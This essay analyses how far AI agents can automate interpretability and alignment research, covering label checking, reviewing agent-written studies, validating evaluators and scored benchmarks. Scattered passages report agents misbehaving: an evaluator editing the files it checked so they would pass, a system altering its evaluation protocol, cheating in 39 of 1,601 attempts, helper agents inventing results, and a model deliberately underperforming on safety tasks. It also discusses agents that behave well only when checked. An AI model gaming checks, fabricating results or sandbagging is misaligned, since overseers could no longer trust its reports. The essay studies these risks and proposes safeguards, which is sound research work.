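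Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers each use the group's software, DECODE, to sort 16,384 language-model features by whether their automated labels were right and, if not, why. Each researcher judged a selection of features and pairs of features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The researchers each made 138 to 168 judgments in about two hours, or less than a minute per judgment. All three ended up with about half of the features classed as well explained. Most of the others were "noisy", meaning they had no coherent pattern for a label to describe.

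To see what the researchers' judgment added, Kim and colleagues took 233 features that at least one researcher had judged by hand and compared those judgments with a rule based only on automated scores. The rule recognized only 10% of the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The researchers recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features, depending on the session. The comparison is somewhat unfair to automated scores, because the rule accepted features with an average score above 0.35, when guessing would give 0.5. The researchers were also stricter in general. They accepted only 55% to 75% of the features that one author, working with help from a language model, considered well explained, while the rule accepted 84%.

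The classifier turned two hours of expert work into 16,384 judgments, but they were not reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the author's answers across all the categories, the researchers' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features included many borderline cases, so the classifier probably does better on ordinary ones.

The researchers also found a kind of error that checking labels one at a time would not reveal. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, so only someone who compared the two features would notice that the first has an arbitrary exception, and that switching it off in an experiment will not affect "state". An SAE with 131,072 features has more than eight billion pairs, so Kim and colleagues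 had their software propose only pairs of features that point in similar directions.

### How many labels to check

A large SAE has too many labels for anyone to read them all, but for some purposes checking a random sample is enough. Suppose a team draws 300 labels at random from a set of 131,072 and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If a fraction p of the labels were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are bad, though that could still be about 1,300 labels.

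If each check takes three minutes, the sample takes 15 hours and the full set about 6,550 hours, more than three years of full-time work. Three minutes is an assumption, longer than the DECODE researchers spent on a judgment and a little shorter than Choi and colleagues' expert took to write a label. At one minute per check, the sample takes five hours and the full set almost 2,200.

At $70 an hour, the 15-hour sample costs $1,050, more than the $743 it would cost to write and score all 131,072 labels at EleutherAI's estimated prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 100-hour example, adding 15 hours of checking would reduce the overall speedup from 1.33 to 1.11.

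However, the sample doesn't have to grow with the set. A sample of 300 labels gives practically the same limit of 1% for 16,000 features as for a million. This favors the larger projects Gustafson had in mind, because a team can label eight times as many features without spending more time on this kind of check.

A sample with no bad labels is unlikely with current methods. If a random sample of 300 had the 38% failure rate that Parkhamchuk and Payne found for Delphi, the team would find 114 bad labels and could estimate that 33% to 44% of the full set was bad, or 43,000 to 57,000 labels. It could fix those 114 but would not know which labels outside the sample were wrong.

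The arithmetic also holds only if the person checking notices every bad label. If they notice only 70%, finding none in a sample of 300 puts an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate, or about 1,860 bad labels. The sample must be random, too. If the 300 labels were chosen because they had high automated scores or a colleague found them interesting, they don't support any conclusion about the rest.

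Checking a random sample of labels is enough to support claims about the whole set, such as "most of these labels are accurate" or "this method makes fewer mistakes than that one". But to claim that five particular features all respond to deception, someone has to check those five.

This check is still needed when only 1% of labels are wrong. Five labels chosen at random would all be right 95% of the time, but researchers find these features by searching the labels for "deception". Suppose ten features in the SAE respond to deception and have correct labels, and ten of the 1,300 bad labels also mention it. Half of the search results are then wrong, even though 99% of all the labels are right. Reading the passages for five features takes 15 minutes at the same assumed rate. Testing them on new sentences and steering the model with each one might take a day, which is still worth the time if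 the paper depends on them.

Showing that a model has no feature for deception is harder. A search of the labels could miss a deception feature whose label is wrong, as with the television feature, and finding no errors in a sample of 300 labels doesn't rule out one among all 131,072. The researcher would have to run text about deception through the model and look at which features are active, whatever their labels.

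## Checking findings produced by AI agents

A scorer can test a feature label by comparing one set of predictions with the feature's activity, but checking an interpretability agent's study means checking its plan, code, results and report, any of which can be wrong. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk posted in November 2025, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

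Tan pointed out that general-purpose agents such as Claude Code will look for a circuit in a model if asked. He described one agent that was supposed to validate a circuit, but its code ran no experiment and only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started from. Other reports, he said, described ablations that were missing from the code, or called a check causal when it wasn't. The blog post *MechEvalAgent*, by Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), draws similar examples from three cases: a replication of a known circuit, an open question about how a model represents sarcasm, and a repository written by people.

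These are good reasons to look at an agent's code before trusting its report. They don't show that review had become the slowest stage, because Tan gave no figures for how long review took or how many studies were waiting for it.

### Thirty studies, reviewed by people and by an agent

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (February 2026) tested an automated evaluator called MechEvalAgent on 30 research outputs. An AI agent had produced 20 of them: ten replications of published interpretability results and ten attempts at open questions, such as how a model handles misspelled words. The other ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

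The evaluator, itself built on Claude Code, works through a checklist of 23 pass-or-fail items. For the items on *coherence*, it checks whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. For *reproducibility*, it runs the code, and then a fresh session of the same model repeats the study without seeing the original report. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which should match to within 5%. For *generalizability*, the evaluator tries the finding on a new model and on new data, and one example that works is enough to pass.

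Three human experts did the same job with the same checklist and took 2.2 hours per output on average. They spent 1 hour on replications, 2.3 hours on open questions and 3.35 hours on human-written repositories. The evaluator usually took less than half an hour on an agent's study and about an hour on a human-written repository.

The experts found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 (77%) and reported 51 more. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, for example, the human reviewer noticed nothing wrong, but the evaluator repeated the work and got a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not stated in the report. In another study, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though the circuit it had found retained −4.2% of the model's normal performance. None of the agent's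 twenty studies passed the item on statistical significance, compared with 60% of the human-written repositories.

Some of the 51 extra failures are probably differences of opinion. The evaluator marked code as redundant when an agent had copied a block to run it on new inputs, but the experts usually didn't. The evaluator and the experts agreed on this item only 30% to 40% of the time, so it could account for about 20 of the extra failures. The total number of extra failures is also uncertain, because the study's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its averages per project imply that the evaluator caught 69 of the 86 failures that humans found and reported 68 others, rather than 51. The catch rate is close to 80% either way.

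Bai and colleagues also tested evaluators with less access. The table shows how often each version agreed with the experts.

| What the evaluator could use | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| All files, without running code | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| All files, and running code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Reading the report is almost enough to judge whether a study is coherent, but not whether it is reproducible. The evaluators that couldn't run code mostly erred by failing work that the experts had passed.

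Reviewers that see only the paper can also be too generous. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers, some of them on interpretability. An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. When other automated reviewers could also see the code and logs, average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, though some of that drop may come from the change of reviewer. Human inspectors found numbers that didn't match the agent's own output files in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

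The 81.1% agreement on generalizability means less than it seems to. The experts found only about three generalizability failures across the 30 outputs, so an evaluator that passed everything would have missed only those. MechEvalAgent caught one of them.

The three experts, who gave the evaluator's reports marks above 4.7 out of 5, also co-authored the study, so they were partly grading their own work. Because only one expert reviewed each output, we can't tell how often two experts would have agreed.

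The study also can't measure how many failures both the evaluator and the experts missed. If the evaluator catches 77% of all failures, the 118 it reported would imply a total of about 153. Together, the evaluator and the experts found 138, so both would have missed about 15. This estimate assumes that every reported failure is real and that the failures experts overlook are no harder for the evaluator to find. If the evaluator and the experts tend to miss the same failures, the number missed by both is higher.

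### Forty studies a week

Suppose agents produce 40 studies a week and a lab has one reviewer with 35 hours a week to review them. At 2.2 hours each, the reviewer clears about 16, and the backlog grows by 24 a week. After ten weeks, 240 studies are waiting, which would take 15 weeks to clear even if the agents stopped. To keep up, the lab needs about two and a half reviewers, or a way to review each study in 52 minutes. Replications took the experts an hour each to review, so if all 40 studies were replications, one reviewer could clear 35 a week.

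An automated first pass takes little human time, since the evaluator can work on many studies overnight. But a reviewer would still have to look at almost every study, because more than 90% of the 30 outputs had at least one reproducibility failure. The lab saves time only if going through the evaluator's findings is faster than a full review. Bai and colleagues timed only reviews that people did from scratch, so any figure for how long going through the findings takes is a guess.

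At 30 minutes per study, the reviewer would get through all 40 in 20 hours and have 15 hours left for full reviews of about seven. The experts found 2.9 failures per output, so 40 similar studies would contain about 116 failures that a human reviewer could find.

| | Full reviews only | First pass, then seven full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that get some review | 16 | 40 |
| Human-findable failures caught | 46 | 94 |
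| Human-findable failures left | 70 | 22 |

The first pass is clearly better by this count, since it leaves 22 failures instead of 70. However, those 22 are in studies that look as if they have passed review, while the 70 would be in studies the lab knows nobody has reviewed.

The 20 failures that the evaluator missed may also be some of the more serious ones. According to Bai and colleagues, they involved interpretation and scope. In one study of how a model handles instructions in several languages, the agent reported that a neuron contributed +0.13. An expert noticed that the number came from the translation task alone, not from an average over the full task as the agent had implied. The checklist counts this error and copied code as one failure each, although the error could undermine the study's main finding and copied code is usually harmless.

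The reviewer should therefore use the 15 spare hours to trace a study's main claims back to the numbers behind them, because rerunning all the code would mostly repeat the evaluator's work.

### Comparing agents with published answers

A lab might review an agent's work less closely if the agent has already solved problems with known answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses for this kind of test. One of them explains how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI).

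The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in each circuit. Most were *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. The agent ran experiments on each component and described the component's function, and Claude then grouped the components that seemed to have the same function. GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched those in the original papers. The agent did fairly well, using about 14 tool calls per component. But it did only about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single pass.

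A match with the published answer doesn't show that the agent worked it out from its experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit directly, it listed the components and their roles from memory. This was easy to miss because Claude hadn't mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. On another task, where the model has to remember which object is in which box, Claude guessed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have studied only a few circuits in detail, and each has few plausible explanations, so a well-informed guess has a good chance of being close.

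To test whether the agent used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled versions. The agent's accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels, but fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. If the agent had relied only on memory, the noise wouldn't have mattered, so it was using the evidence to some extent. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could have come from memory, or the real pattern could still have been visible.

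An agent may be right even when its answer differs from the published one, because the published answer may be incomplete. An earlier paper had described an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A test that treats the published description as correct would penalize the agent for reporting its experimental results.

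One proposed test needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. For each pair of heads, the test separately swaps the weights that control which tokens a head attends to and the weights that control what information it passes on. It measures how much each swap changes the model's next-token predictions and takes the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

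A good grouping puts heads close to others in the same group and far from the rest. A head's *silhouette score* measures this as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.2. Across five tasks, the experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's were in between, from −0.13 to 0.07.

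This test measures only the grouping. An agent could group the heads correctly, misdescribe their function and still get the same score. An agent that remembered the experts' grouping would also do well, so the test doesn't solve the memorization problem. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unaddressed.

### Who checks the evaluator?

Tan concluded that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is also automated to some extent. Much of evaluation is suitable for automation, since a program can run code, compare numbers and repeat an ablation. Agents can even find some faults in their own papers, as the self-reviews in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) show.

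Automated checking can go further in mathematics than in interpretability, which has no equivalent of a proof checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and physical science. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and a computer checked some of the proofs step by step. They still estimate that a full human review of a few weeks' output would take them months. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

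Someone must then validate the evaluator, and Tan admitted that his group didn't know how to do this. If another agent does it, that agent needs validating as well, and so on.

The regress can stop at any level where people know the right answer independently. Barez and colleagues suggest testing automated pipelines on features that people already understand, and on features built to fool the pipelines. They also suggest having experts review a random sample of the output, such as 5%, without knowing which items the automated checks have flagged. A lab could similarly test an evaluator on whole studies by taking a sound study, limiting its code to the first 20 examples, and seeing whether the evaluator notices.

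Human opinion is a less reliable standard. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.41 between the scores that different human reviewers gave the same papers. An automated reviewer's scores correlated with human scores about as weakly, at 0.42.

How much a validated evaluator helps also depends on why a finding is wrong. Honest errors, such as a bug or a forgotten setting, are the easiest to deal with. A second evaluator that makes different mistakes will catch many of the errors the first one missed. If each independently misses 23% of failures, only about 5% will get past both.

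If both evaluators have the same blind spots, the second one adds nothing, and 23% still get through. This can easily happen when the researcher and the evaluator are the same model. Bai and colleagues suspect that memorized results led some agents to draw conclusions that their own data didn't support. The study with −4.2% performance was a replication of the IOI circuit, which Claude has memorized. Their evaluator caught the contradiction, but an evaluator that has memorized the same answer might accept it too readily. Human investigators make mistakes somewhat independently, as Barez and colleagues note, while a single model can repeat the same mistake across everything it analyzes. Using a different company's model as the evaluator may help, and so may testing the evaluator on questions whose answers aren't in any training data.

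Deliberate misreporting would be harder to handle. An agent's error rate in a random sample normally indicates its error rate elsewhere, but an agent that misreports on purpose could behave well whenever it expects a check. The known cases don't establish intent. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that its research system changed the evaluation protocol in some runs. A reader who finds an ablation in the report but not in the code can't tell whether the agent lied or wrote a confused summary.

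Labs can protect themselves by keeping the records out of the agents' control, even if they don't know the agents' intent. Bai and colleagues restricted access to the files and monitored them for changes, and Zhang and colleagues gave their automated reviewers read-only access. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences generate the document for reviewers directly from the executed code, so that authors can't hide limitations by rewriting the text. Random checks also work better if the agent can't predict them.

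### When validation pays for itself

Validating an evaluator takes time that the lab could have spent reviewing studies. Let V be the hours needed for validation, H the hours for a full human review, and h the human hours for a review that relies on the evaluator. For N studies, validation saves time if V + Nh is less than NH, or

N > V / (H − h)

A validation like that of Bai and colleagues takes 30 × 2.2 = 66 hours. If H is 2.2 and h is the assumed 0.5, it saves that much time after 39 studies, which is about one week's output in the example. A team that produces ten studies a year should review them all instead, which takes 22 hours a year. Having two experts review each output during validation, to see how often they disagree, would raise the threshold from 39 studies to 78.

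The 66 hours give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. With 87 human-found failures, a measured rate of 77% means the true rate is probably between 68% and 86%. Estimating the rate for rare failures would take much longer. If one study in 20 contains a serious fabrication, experts would have to spend about 1,320 hours reviewing about 600 studies to find 30 examples. Planting 30 fabrications in sound studies would take much less time, but they would have to resemble real ones.

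The formula also treats a review with the evaluator as a substitute for a full review. When other people will rely on a study, a 77% catch rate isn't good enough, and a person should review it in full.

An evaluator's validation also goes out of date. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compared its automated reviewer's decisions with past human decisions at ICLR, but a reviewer that does well on those papers may do worse on papers written by agents. The reviewer that rated Claude Code's papers highly had also been calibrated on ICLR's scale. A new model can make the evaluator better or worse, or change the kinds of mistakes in the studies it evaluates. Barez and colleagues recommend revisiting earlier analyses when the pipeline improves or the model under study changes.

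How often the lab has to repeat the validation determines whether its one reviewer can keep up. Going through the evaluator's findings takes 20 hours a week, and full reviews of a random 5%, or two studies, take another 4.4. This leaves 10.6 hours for validation. If the lab repeats the 66-hour validation every 13 weeks, it takes about five hours a week, and the reviewer has time to spare. If the lab has to repeat it more often than about every six weeks because of new models, the queue starts growing again.

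## Choosing hypotheses and judging what results mean

The lab with 40 studies a week also has to decide what the studies should be about, and what to conclude from the ones that pass review. An evaluator like MechEvalAgent can confirm that an agent's code runs and its numbers repeat, but a reproducible study can still answer a question that nobody needed answered. The usual name for what is missing is *research judgment*, which here means four tasks:

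- picking a question, such as whether an internal signal for recorded evidence is worth looking for
- noticing an artifact, such as a perfect score that comes from a bug
- abandoning a line of work, for example after several labels for a feature have failed
- deciding what a finding shows, such as whether a feature that is active on passages about footage represents evidence or only crime stories

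These tasks are spread across several stages. In the 100-hour example, they would take up some of the time spent on choosing hypotheses, verification and write-up. If they took ten hours in total and stayed at human speed, the overall speedup could never exceed tenfold.

Two 2026 studies give some idea of whether these tasks have to stay at human speed. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, but their results were nearly opposite.

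### Agents on two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents couldn't have memorized the answers the way Claude had memorized the IOI circuit, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary conference review is a much noisier test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would reject about half of the accepted papers.

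One of the two questions was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. The other was how to build a detector that uses a tabular-data model's internals to warn when the model becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate credit for GPUs. It could also start helper agents and get reviews from AI tools.

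The authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU machines without help, so the engineering wasn't the problem. The literature reviews impressed both authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas.

When those hypotheses ran into problems, both agents gave up on ideas too early and then stayed too long with what was left. Within 14 hours, the detector agent had rejected all six approaches it tried, mostly using artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of designing a better test or starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that a model's internals offer no advantage for this kind of detection. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours.

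The detector agent also misjudged what its results showed. It went from a few failed signals to a general claim of impossibility, which Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called "a huge leap". The agent's individual results may well have been right, since in Nguyen's own experience these signals don't work.

The agents did better at noticing artifacts. When one result seemed to overturn the detector agent's findings, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent had caught all five. But the persona agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could make the agent's control over the trait look stronger than it was.

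An AI reviewer had questioned that measure too. The AI reviews included many of the objections that human experts later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it had no good papers to review, so it is unclear whether it recognizes bad papers or rejects everything.

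The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to its summary of the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. But the study covered only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report, which may have encouraged the negative results. The study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs.

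A bug in the software that ran the agents made them lose some of their working memory 14 times in the detector run and five times in the persona run. To check whether the software caused the agents' mistakes, the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent improved on the earlier run by finding a dataset with real changes in it, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

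Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median estimate of a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Of the 11 who answered a question about errors, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of them. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were poor at abandoning work and interpreting results, but not that people must keep doing these tasks. Runs with more reasoning were already better than the pilots.

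### Agents on ten measurable problems

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, came from Anthropic's fellowship program. It covered ten *alignment failures*, which are behaviors that a model's developers don't want, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Benchmarks can measure all ten.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model with it, and received a score. The agents could see a shared leaderboard and reuse each other's code.

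The score starts with the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a method raises a model's score on a benchmark from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, it has closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their closed fractions, so the agents couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. With two benchmarks, closing 50% of one gap and 8% of the other gives √(0.50 × 0.08) = 0.20, less than the ordinary average of 0.29. If even one benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero.

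For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop them. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

The humans had no chance to see a score and try again, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans had about four ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would come out about eight points too high and the best of four about three. Luck doesn't explain everything, because the agents' top methods also beat the untrained model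 on a new benchmark for all ten failures, though that check didn't include the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The experiment shows that agents which had read the literature and could test their ideas didn't need a person to choose the starting point. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had access to the same survey of earlier human research.

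### What the score did

A research question is *scored* if a program can rate any proposed answer, and *unscored* if a person has to judge the answers. The alignment failures were scored and the two unpublished questions were not.

| | Shadow evaluations | Automated alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time allowed | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Feedback on each attempt | Written reviews by AI tools | A number, after about half an hour of training |
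| Who decided what counts as success | The original authors, mostly afterwards | The researchers, beforehand |
| Result | Both papers rejected | Ahead of the best human idea on all seven failures compared |

When the agents' methods were scored, a bad hypothesis wasted half an hour of GPU time, so the agents didn't need to choose well. They also didn't explore very widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from an earlier paper. But they could abandon an approach, and on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), they switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. The same model handled this task badly in the shadow evaluations.

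The studies also differ in other ways, including the number of agents and the length of each experiment, so the score may not explain all of the difference in results. The agents in the shadow evaluations did get some feedback from an AI reviewer that kept rating their drafts, but the ratings stayed at "weak reject" or worse despite repeated revisions. A score that rises slightly with each small improvement may be much easier to work with than a rating that stays the same.

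Other evidence fits this explanation. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), attributes agents' credible results on machine learning benchmarks to the strong mechanical signal those benchmarks provide. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months tuning a small model's training by hand, and that an agent then took one night to find improvements he had missed. Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop where objective metrics exist, though he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to "softer" work.

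Scores can also create new artifacts. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a better score by chance. People also had to decide what the score should include. A method had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the test for this could detect only large losses. The winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because every drop was within the test's margin of error.

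Much of the human judgment in this study came before the agents started. People chose the ten failures, picked the benchmarks, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. These choices mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalize.

### Which interpretability questions have a score

Feature labels already have automated scores, though labeling methods can raise their scores without producing better labels. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) extends automated scoring to whole investigations. It rates an agent's work with SAEs on activation selectivity, activation rank and causal steering. Roughly, these measure whether a feature responds only to the intended concept, how it compares with the SAE's other features, and whether steering with it works.

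*SAEScientist-Bench* compares four models' scores with their scores on a general index of AI ability. Of these four, Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the benchmark, at 65.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest, at 57.3. The correlation between the models' rankings on the benchmark and on the general index is 0.8, but for causal steering it is only 0.4. With four models, a correlation of at least 0.8 would happen by chance one time in six, so it is too early to say that generally better models will also be better at interpretability.

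*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, an essay that uses interpretability as its case study, argues that progress in the field can be verified automatically. A method that explains a model should make the model's behavior easier to predict. A program can therefore score the method by how much it helps with prediction, without evaluating whether the explanation is good.

The essay proposes tasks that are expensive to solve by watching the model's behavior but easy to check. For example, given a set of possible training examples, which one would improve the model most? Brute force can supply the correct answer, by training on each example in turn. The scoring then works in four steps:

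1. A research agent develops an interpretability method, using one set of tasks for practice.
2. The method analyzes the model once, without access to the tasks that will be used for scoring, much as researchers train an SAE before they know what they will use it for.
3. Another agent attempts the scoring tasks twice, with the analysis and without it.
4. The method earns a higher score if the analysis makes the second agent more accurate or reduces the computing it needs.

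The research agent never sees the scoring tasks, so it can't build a separate trick for each one. The essay estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough. It rules out language models as judges because a method trained to get high scores from a judge would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the model.

This is only a proposal, and it assumes AI systems that can match scientists at leading labs on well-defined projects lasting about a month. Current tools might not score well. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, haven't clearly helped interpretability agents.

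A rising score might not bring more understanding, either. Assuming the optimization works, the essay gives a 5% chance that it will lead to a full translation of networks into terms people understand, and a 35% chance that it will explain a large part of their performance. It gives 25% to a collection of task-specific tools with no general insight, and 15% to methods that win without using interpretability. The remaining 20% covers other outcomes. By these estimates, the score is about as likely to rise without much insight (40%) as with it (40%).

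The essay also describes questions this approach is poorly suited to. If a model is scheming toward a goal that spans much more text than any of the scoring tasks, a method's good score on those tasks gives little reason to expect it to detect the scheming. Conceptual questions are harder still, because someone trying to work out what it means for a model to be power-seeking is still looking for a metric and can't start from one.

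| Question | Possible score | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| What text activates this feature? | How well the label predicts activity | Designers of the labeling tool |
| Has someone hidden a flaw in this model? | Whether the investigator finds the flaw | The team that planted it |
| Does this method help to predict behavior? | Accuracy and computing saved on unseen tasks | Whoever selects the tasks |
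| Is the model pursuing a long-term goal? | None that clearly works | – |
| Is this feature worth understanding? | None | – |

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a forum post, suggests giving AI as many of the scored questions as possible, so that people have more time to decide which metrics are worth improving and to interpret surprising results. The post argues that even an AI that people don't trust could do this work, because anyone can check the score. But a score doesn't show whether the AI could have done better. The post mentions that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

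### How human effort grows with the work

Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which divides human work with AI into four kinds, is a model of what happens when some decisions always need a person. A task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are *novel*, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify them. If each kind of work costs a fixed amount per decision, total human effort is:

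H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three c terms are the human effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up work. In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel and human effort is 0.84 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision. A better agent, which makes fewer mistakes and catches most of its own, reduces this to 0.36. A task with 100 decisions then takes 36 units instead of 84, but the effort still doubles to 72 for a task with 200 decisions.

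The simulations don't test this proportionality, because they use the model's own assumptions. There are five:

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent and need similar effort | One broad decision can settle many smaller ones |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | Partly predictable decisions soften the contrast, but effort still grows with the task |
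| Checking means inspecting the output | Automated tests can keep the checking effort roughly constant |
| People know in advance what they want | In exploratory work, they have to keep reacting to results |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | The novel share can shrink as the work goes on |

The model's result follows from its first two assumptions, mainly the constant novel share. Even if automated tests made checking effortless, people would still have to specify ν × E decisions. But if the agent learned so quickly that the chance of needing a person fell to 1/2 at the second decision, 1/3 at the third and so on, 100 decisions would need a person about five times, and 200 decisions about six times. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but says that no current system learns so quickly.

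Automatic checking still reduces the effort per decision in this model. In one of Liang's illustrative formulas, a task where 80% of decisions are novel takes 0.87 units of effort per decision when nothing can be checked automatically and 0.18 when everything can. These figures come from assumed values, not measurements.

Liang also allows for an exception, where human effort doesn't grow with the task because someone can state the whole objective in advance and a machine can check the result. The alignment study came close, because a single choice of benchmarks for one failure covered about 150 attempts. But Liang warns that most goals come with preferences that people discover only when they see a result. For example, a researcher who asked for a less deceptive model might well object if it also became worse at following instructions.

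For scored questions, judgment can take about the same time no matter how many answers the agents try, but it has to start again with each new question. Suppose choosing and testing a score takes 20 hours. The lab's 40 weekly studies would need 20 hours of this work if they all attempted the same question, but 800 hours, or about 23 weeks of the reviewer's time, if each addressed a different one.

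## Whether faster stages can substitute for slower ones

A researcher who can test only one hypothesis this month has to choose it carefully. If agents could run experiments in almost no time, the researcher could have an agent list fifty hypotheses and test them all. Fast experiments would then replace some of the slow human work of choosing, and the third premise of the Amdahl argument, that stages can't substitute for each other, would be false.

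Whether testing many hypotheses can replace choosing one carefully depends mostly on the test. Suppose a carefully chosen hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, and each of an agent's fifty hypotheses has a 2% chance. An automated test passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. The carefully chosen hypothesis is true and passes 24% of the time. At least one true hypothesis from the agent's list passes 55% of the time, so testing the list is more likely to find a true hypothesis.

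On average, about 3.3 of the fifty pass, and only 0.8 of them are true. Someone has to check which ones, which takes about seven hours at 2.2 hours each, the average review time in Bai and colleagues' study. Choosing hypotheses took 15 hours in the 100-hour example. But if the test passes more than about 12% of the false hypotheses, checking takes more than 15 hours. Without an automated test, someone has to check all fifty results, which takes 110 hours, more than the original project.

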